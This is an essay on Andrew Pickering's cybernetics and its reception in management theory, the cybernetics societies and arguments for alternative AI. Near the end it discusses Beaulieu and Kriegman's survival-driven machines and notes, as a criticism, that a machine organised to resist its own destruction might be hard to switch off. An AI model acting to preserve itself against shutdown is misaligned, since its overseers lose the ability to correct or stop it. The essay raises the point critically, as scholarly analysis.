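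The vetoes also work only if people respect them. Beer's largest attempt to apply the model was Project Cybersyn, a system for managing Chile's economy under Salvador Allende from 1971 to 1973. Critics on the left and right called it technocratic. Pickering concedes that a one-way flow of orders could easily replace the mutual adjustment, and that some factions in Chile hoped to run Cybersyn that way after the military coup.

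Pickering therefore compares it with Team Syntegrity, a later scheme of Beer's that has no top level. The scheme is modelled on an icosahedron, a solid with twelve corners and thirty edges. Each corner represents a topic, and each edge represents a person who joins the discussions at both ends. Every topic has five people, and ideas can travel from group to group until they return to the people who proposed them. Pickering values both schemes as practical ways of organising democratic decisions, whatever policies people choose.

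### What management writers took from him

Management cyberneticians knew Beer's Viable System Model long before Pickering wrote about it. By the early 1980s Beer could list banks, publishers and governments among his clients. Pickering could offer them only a new interpretation, which people in the field were willing to consider. The cybernetics journal *Kybernetes* published his paper on Beer in 2004, and Raul Espejo, a specialist in the model who had worked on Cybersyn, made suggestions on the final draft.

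Michael C. Jackson, an emeritus professor at the University of Hull, is among the best-known writers on systems thinking in management. In *Critical Systems Thinking and the Management of Complexity* (2019), he names *The Cybernetic Brain* as the book he most enjoyed reading while preparing his own, and guesses that this is because he is a child of the 1960s. He also gives "British Cybernetics" its own section. He may have adopted that label from Pickering, but neither this nor his praise commits him to Pickering's ontology.

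Jackson later came much closer to Pickering's position. In *Critical Systems Thinking*, Jackson (2024) gives up the search for accurate representations of reality and treats theories as instruments for guiding action. He credits this change to another systems thinker, Zhichang Zhu, and to pragmatism, the philosophy that judges ideas by their practical consequences. Pickering calls the pragmatist William James his "real hero", so the resemblance between the two positions probably comes from pragmatism.

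Jackson's standards for a practical method may explain why he makes so little use of Pickering's ontology. He leaves complexity theory out of the practical part of his 2019 book because he thinks it describes the world well but has produced no usable method. The ontology would fail the same test. A manager who accepts that the world is unknowable still has to decide what to change, and the Viable System Model helps with that decision even if the manager has never thought about ontology.

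The field's arguments about the model concern power. Espinosa (2025), in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, reviews Jackson's criticism that the model is "unitary", meaning that it assumes a shared purpose, and that it cannot deal with individual, social and political issues. She notes that he has since become more supportive of the model. His original criticism is also relevant to Pickering's reading, because employees who fear dismissal are unlikely to use a veto that the model's diagram gives them.

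The economist Dan Davies brought Beer to a wider public with *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), in which he uses Beer to examine why institutions produce results that everyone involved claims not to want. His main concern is the "accountability sink", a system that hands decisions to a rule book so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. Davies also considers what might have happened if the world had embraced cybernetics, which sounds much like Pickering's "another future". The similarity alone is poor evidence that Davies borrowed from Pickering, because their books address different problems and both men could have taken the question from Beer's own writings.

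### "Ontology" at the Cybernetics Society

Pickering's relations with organised cybernetics have been more awkward. He said in 2025 that when he talked about ontology at cybernetics meetings, the "old guard" made fun of him and claimed not to know what the word meant.

Alex Andrew, who reviewed Pickering's book for *Kybernetes* in 2011, raised the same difficulty in a friendlier way. He suggested that "general approach" or "methodology" might also describe what Pickering meant by "ontology". Fazi, reading the book as a philosopher, had a similar doubt. If they are right, a cybernetician can learn from the book's examples without the ontology Pickering uses to unite them.

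Andrew still thoroughly recommended the book. He pointed out that statisticians and others also study uncertainty, but granted that they mostly consider uncertain values within a fixed structure, while in life the structure can be uncertain too. He also warned that some of the people Pickering thanked might be displeased, because Pickering had caricatured them as saying that they built machines in their youth and "now we do serious epistemology". They belonged to second-order cybernetics, the later branch that includes the observer in the system observed.

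In his 2025 talk at Loughborough University, Pickering extended this criticism to the whole field, which he called a backwater. He sees two topics as dominant: the Viable System Model, with its questions of governance, and second-order cybernetics, with its interest in conversation. He said neither has much "sparkle". He complained that the societies had dropped the robots and interactive artworks that once drew crowds, and that they ignored the environment and possible allies in science studies. They also changed the subject when he mentioned Eastern spirituality, although Beer had taught tantric yoga. His most sympathetic audience had been at the London Buddhist Centre.

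The societies have a good answer to part of this. The two topics he finds dull come from his own heroes, since Beer devised the Viable System Model and Pask developed Conversation Theory. Andrew noticed that Pickering's chapter on Pask emphasised the theatrical and artistic work over the formal side of that theory. Pickering and the societies have each kept the part of Pask that suits them. His complaint about the missing machines is still reasonable, but it concerns emphasis, and the same complaint can be made about him. The Cybernetics Society also gave him a session, advertised as "Pickering's Cybernetics", so it did not shut him out.

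### Is the field a backwater?

Several recent ventures count against his verdict. In 2023 the Cybernetics Society launched an open-access journal, *Enacting Cybernetics*, about the many ways people can practise cybernetics in the world, which is close to the practical emphasis he finds missing. Pickering had also called for new academic units, and the Australian National University has one, the School of Cybernetics. Dwivedi and Midgley's *Festschrift for Mike Jackson* lists it among Gerald Midgley's affiliations.

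Pangaro directs a Laboratory for Cybernetics in the architecture school at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Engaging Wicked Challenges* (Pangaro, 2026) introduces students to cybernetics through problems such as climate change and social justice. Another Carnegie Mellon course description makes conversation central to cybernetics, so the field can grow without moving in Pickering's direction. Pangaro also leads #NewMacy, an American Society for Cybernetics project that looks back to the Macy conferences.

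Jackson reports a resurgence of interest in the wider field of systems thinking, and Britain now has a government-recognised professional body and an apprenticeship for systems practitioners. But he also says that universities rarely teach the subject and that many of the newcomers know little of its history. The field is founding journals and laboratories, so "backwater" is too harsh, though these are still modest compared with the place cybernetics held in the 1950s.

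There is no good evidence that any of these ventures exists because of Pickering. He instead cited one of them, Pangaro's #NewMacy, when he called for a new series of meetings to bring cyberneticians together with roboticists, artists, Buddhists and political theorists. He had tried this on a small scale and thought it worked very well, but it "fizzled out". By 2025 he doubted that existing cybernetics could be the centre of such a group, and he proposed calling it "Another Future" instead.

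## What part does he play in arguments for alternatives to mainstream AI?

Pickering has said little about present-day artificial intelligence, and his most direct remarks are a few answers in an interview. Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, asked him about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by trial and error and provides no readable account of how it plays. The lack of an account didn't trouble Pickering, who thinks all knowledge develops in a "black box way". In cybernetics, a black box is anything people deal with through its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works inside. He objected that neural networks basically recognise patterns, which he considers a poor model of human knowledge because "we don't walk around just pointing to things and saying 'cat,' 'dog.'"

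Pickering added that mainstream AI reinforces "a very thin model of people as disembodied knowers" and that modernity depends on this model. He associates the rational, logical brain with neoliberalism, and the performative brain of cybernetics with the nonmodern projects in his book.

The remark about cats and dogs fits an image classifier better than it fits AlphaGo. AlphaGo uses the patterns it recognises on the board to choose moves, and it learned which moves work by playing. Pickering says much the same of people in the same interview, that "we can never know what will work til we've tried it". A better objection would be that a program can rehearse Go millions of times because the rules are fixed and known, which is not true of the world as Pickering describes it.

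### Brooks's robots

In *The Cybernetic Brain*, as Goodwin recounts, Pickering places the robots of Rodney Brooks in the tradition of Walter's tortoises and outside symbolic AI, the older approach that stores knowledge as symbols and works on them by rules. Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, used what he called a subsumption architecture. He stacked simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and linked each fairly directly to the robot's sensors and motors. Some behaviours could override others, and the robot needed no central map of the room.

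This lineage gives cybernetics a descendant inside AI research, but neural networks have since displaced the symbolic systems it opposed in most of the field. Doing without hand-written rules therefore no longer sets a machine apart from the mainstream. Anyone who wants to use Pickering's work to criticize a language model has to find some other fault in the model.

### A path that AI did not take

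In *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs*, Emerson draws on Pickering as a historian. She wrote the talk for a September 2025 symposium in Austria called "Reenacting Dartmouth", after the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field. She argues that criticisms of AI and alternative versions of it both predate the term. John McCarthy, who coined it, reportedly wanted to set his group apart from cybernetics and keep Norbert Wiener out. Emerson wants small, local and ecologically minded kinds of AI. She counts only a handful of scholars who are recovering the history of such alternatives, and names Pickering, Yuk Hui and Matteo Pasquinelli, who wrote a social history of AI.

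She takes from Pickering the argument that "control" in British cybernetics meant adaptation. But in his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, Ashby looks for "a logic of pure mechanism" that would yield a specification for an artificial brain. She says this seems, at first glance, to lay the groundwork for the disembodied AI she opposes. She answers with Ashby's 1948 article of the same title, in which he calls the brain an acting machine, and with Pickering's reading of that phrase. Beer's *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) poses a similar problem for her. Much of it seems to be about applying thinking machines to management, and it is only near the end that Beer dismisses as absurd the inference that human beings are really just machines.

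Ashby poses less of a difficulty than he seems to, because a mechanism can have a body. The main machine in Ashby's 1952 book is the homeostat, which only pushes and responds to being pushed. But Ashby did hope to specify how to build a brain, an ambition he shared with the founders of AI. Emerson concludes that early cybernetics held contradictory ideas, sometimes within a single book, so people can still trace a path from it to present-day AI. This agrees with Pickering's admission in 2025 that his story included only some of the cyberneticians' work.

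Emerson makes brief but real use of Pickering. Her history shows that people had other ideas about machines and brains, but it can't show that those ideas would have worked. She accepts that the kinds of AI she favours will probably never be profitable and maintains only that they are possible. But she is too quick to dismiss the mainstream. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would prove unsolved mathematical theorems. She includes this forecast among the claims she calls astonishing and poorly supported, but AI systems have since proved such theorems.

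### Models that change what they predict

De Unánue and Sobrino, two researchers at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, make the most practical use of Pickering's ideas. Their paper *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) presents thirteen theses about machine learning in government, public health and criminal justice. They credit Pickering with the distinction between representational and performative ontologies. Their main conclusion is that people should judge a model by what happens when an institution uses it.

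One of their examples is a system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Clinic staff contact the patients at highest risk, which keeps some of them from dropping out. Their records then become part of the data for the next model. Suppose the first model treated missed appointments as a warning sign, and the staff's calls worked. In the new records, patients who miss appointments mostly stay in care, so the retrained model may rate them as low risk. If the staff then stop calling them, they may start dropping out again.

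Juan Perdomo and colleagues had put this kind of loop into mathematics in 2020. If D(θ) stands for the data that appear once a model θ is in use, a model θ* is "performatively stable" when

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

Retraining such a model on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model again, rather like a homeostat coming to rest. This stability doesn't guarantee a good result, since a clinic's model could stop changing while patients kept leaving. De Unánue and Sobrino therefore want institutions to keep monitoring a model's effects and revise its objectives when necessary. They cite Beer's Viable System Model as a precedent for this continuous feedback.

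They judge a system against what the organisation already does. They describe one meant to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial. Its developers compared it with the rule that court services were using, and it produced a smaller and more equitable jail population, which was enough to make it useful. They also argue that overall accuracy matters less than accuracy among the cases an organisation can act on. If a clinic can call only fifty patients, it needs to know how many of the fifty on its list really are about to leave.

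### Is a model the "best representation"?

The first thesis is that a well-trained model is "the best representation of the system in question", as far as the data at hand allow. This sounds like the view Pickering opposes. But De Unánue and Sobrino use "best" to mean the best available compression of regularities that somebody can exploit, not a true representation, and they accept that other data or another algorithm would give a different compression.

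With that qualification, the thesis fits some of Pickering's cybernetics. It fits Beer, whose managers were supposed to keep revising their models, better than it fits the homeostat, which has no model to revise. Pickering says in Davenport's interview that knowledge is at most part of getting along in the world. But the thesis mostly removes the sharp contrast between representing and performing, because it counts representations among the things that act.

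It also conflicts with the paper's own standard of judging models by their effects. The model that best predicts which patients will leave may pick out people who would leave even if someone called them. A less accurate model might find patients who would stay if called, and by that standard the clinic should prefer it.

Part of the trouble is that "performative" has two meanings. Pickering uses it for the way people and things act on one another. The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie, on whom De Unánue and Sobrino also rely, use it for theories that change what they describe. MacKenzie's example is a formula for pricing financial options, which became more accurate because traders used it. The HIV case involves only this second meaning, in which representations have effects. De Unánue and Sobrino also call their position materialist, in a sense they say Pickering developed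 "in dialogue with the Marxian tradition". Pickering admires a line of Marx's, but in the 2021 interview he finds little Marxist influence on cybernetics apart from Beer's sympathies.

Pickering gives the paper a philosophical frame, which affects how De Unánue and Sobrino describe their work. The work itself came earlier, since De Unánue co-wrote the 2020 paper on the HIV system. The theses concern ordinary machine learning rather than a different kind of machine, and they exclude uses such as predicting protein structures, where the prediction doesn't change the thing predicted. De Unánue and Sobrino call their paper programmatic and leave detailed case studies for later, so they haven't yet shown that institutions do better by adopting the theses as a whole.

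### Machines that grow their own senses

Pickering might seem more useful to researchers who want different hardware. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that having a body doesn't make a machine embodied. A robot's designers have already decided what it can sense and do, whereas an organism can develop a new sense if something in its surroundings affects it and responding helps it survive. On this view, a program that never moves through space might be more embodied than a walking robot.

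The paper cites Pickering once, for "Beyond design", which is about biological computers. It is one of five citations supporting the statement that systems which seek to survive are "inveterate problem-solvers". Engineers can exploit this by making an organism's survival depend on doing something they want. Beer's attempt to have a pond manage a factory is a similar idea, so the citation is apt, but the paper's argument would stand without it.

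The paper draws more on Pask, whom Beaulieu and Kriegman quote at length on the difference between a component and a self-organising system. Engineers want each component to do one known job, so an electrical valve that also responds to heat or vibration is a bad valve. Pask's electrochemical ear depended on such stray sensitivities, and it was trained with a supply of energy as the reward.

Giving a language model arms and wheels wouldn't answer their argument, which is a problem for Pickering's complaint about disembodied AI. Their method of control also differs from the symmetric arrangements he favours. They compare a machine that must please its users to survive with an employee who has to work to eat. They want ordinary people to control such machines, and they propose taking power away from any machine whose decisions its users dislike. But a machine organised to resist its own destruction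 might be hard to switch off, and the paper doesn't show how users could keep control of it.

### Arguments that do without him

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Agent Cybernetics" as a science of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. It builds on Wiener, Ashby, Heinz von Foerster and Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who studied how to make reliable systems from unreliable parts. Its 52 references don't include Pickering. Wang, Yang and colleagues want agents to do better at the tasks companies already give them, so they have little reason to consult his book about a different future.

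Eryk Salvaggio (2024), in *Digital Dish 2024*, is much closer to Pickering in spirit. He argues that Pask's Musicolour was more conversational than GPT-4 or the image generator Midjourney, because musician and machine each changed in response to the other. ChatGPT, he writes, doesn't remember its users or adapt to them. Agents that keep memories between tasks have weakened this objection, though storing a note about a user still isn't close to what Pask meant by conversation. Salvaggio doesn't cite Pickering, relying instead on Pask's papers, Pangaro, and a 2008 chapter by Bird and Di Paolo about Pask's "maverick machines".

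More surprisingly, Evgeny Morozov's essay "The AI We Deserve" (Boston Review, 2024) never mentions Pickering. In it, Morozov asks what AI's "missing Other" might have been if the Cold War had not shaped computer science. He certainly knew Pickering's work. Goodwin reports that Morozov thought the book "awful" but doesn't give his reasons, and in 2022 Morozov interviewed Pickering at length for The Santiago Boys.

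Morozov starts instead from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist. Storm contrasted design, which begins with a goal, with the habit of noticing that a stone in a field would make a spearhead. Beer similarly preferred materials that already do something useful. Morozov also draws on the philosopher John Dewey and on Latin American projects, including Cybersyn. He thinks computers could help citizens explore different futures, provided a political movement first frees the technology from corporate and military control.

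Morozov also blames cybernetics for part of the problem, arguing that AI inherited its fixation on goals from people who studied guided missiles and thermostats. Pickering could reply that this describes Wiener's cybernetics and not Ashby's, but Ashby's homeostat has a fixed goal too. It can change its settings, but not the target position of its magnets. Musicolour is a better answer to Morozov, because Pask didn't specify what a good performance would be.

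### What do AI agents do to the contrast?

Long before AI agents became common, Fazi noted in *Cybernetics in Action* that Pickering's book has little about digital computing. She suspected that his split between representation and performance would be hard to apply to computing. Computation involves both notation and execution. For example, a command to delete a file is a string of symbols, and running it deletes the file.

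An AI agent works by repeating this step. Wang and colleagues describe it as

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where cₜ is the agent's running record of the task, aₜ its latest action and oₜ what comes back from the world. The language model chooses each action on the basis of the record so far. An agent repairing a program, for example, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, sometimes over thousands of steps. Its text describes the problem and also changes it.

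Much of the paper's advice sounds like Pickering. An agent should treat its surroundings as a black box, first try actions that take little effort and do no harm, learn from errors and assume the documentation may be wrong. Wang and colleagues call reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring, a special case of cybernetics. They also adapt Ashby's idea of ultrastability, using a fast loop to keep an agent on its task and a slower one to revise the goal when the first keeps failing.

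But they also want agents to have models of the world, so that an agent can predict what a destructive command will do before running it. A homeostat detects a bad setting by trying it, which would be a poor method for an agent that can delete files. The paper's agents are therefore both representational and performative, as one would expect from Fazi's objection.

Pickering's remark about pattern recognition no longer describes what these systems do. An agent that writes, tests and corrects a program does more than name what it sees, and "knower" is too narrow a word for it. "Disembodied" still applies to most agents in the everyday sense, although some language models now control robots. Technical progress does less to weaken his claim about the thin model of people, because that claim concerns how AI leads people to see themselves. More capable agents might even make the effect worse.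 Pickering would need evidence about people to support the claim, and he offers none in the interview.

No adaptive machine in the tradition he describes has matched such results. Pask gave up Musicolour in 1957 after it had appeared in a few nightclubs, and Beer's pond never managed a factory. Lack of money partly explains this, as Fazi says, but the cyberneticians also lacked a good enough method. A homeostat that fails just steps to its next setting, whereas neural network training calculates how to change each connection to reduce the error, so it can adjust billions of them together. Ashby's own estimate for a hundred fully connected units shows how poorly the homeostat's kind of search scales.

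Pickering's defenders can reply that he isn't competing on benchmarks. In his 2025 talk, he never discusses current AI. He praises the old projects for their originality and for bringing his ontology "down to earth", and he hopes they will add up to "a politics of practices". In The Santiago Boys, he grants that Silicon Valley contains diluted elements of cybernetics but says the pursuit of profit and market supremacy dominates them. By that standard, an agent could pass every test and still serve a narrow purpose, and Musicolour doesn't need to outperform other systems.

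This is a fair defence of the projects as art and as politics, but it doesn't support Pickering's suggestion that machines without representations are especially good at coping with an unknown world, which is a claim about performance. Agents are evidence against that claim, because they have a huge store of learned representations and still adapt by acting. The difference in aims is about who chooses the goals and who has to adapt, and people can argue about that without settling whether a machine represents the world. De Unánue and Sobrino raise the question for public services and leave the choice to "stakeholders". But they define a good model as one that has the effects its institution intends, so the patients on the clinic's list may have no say.
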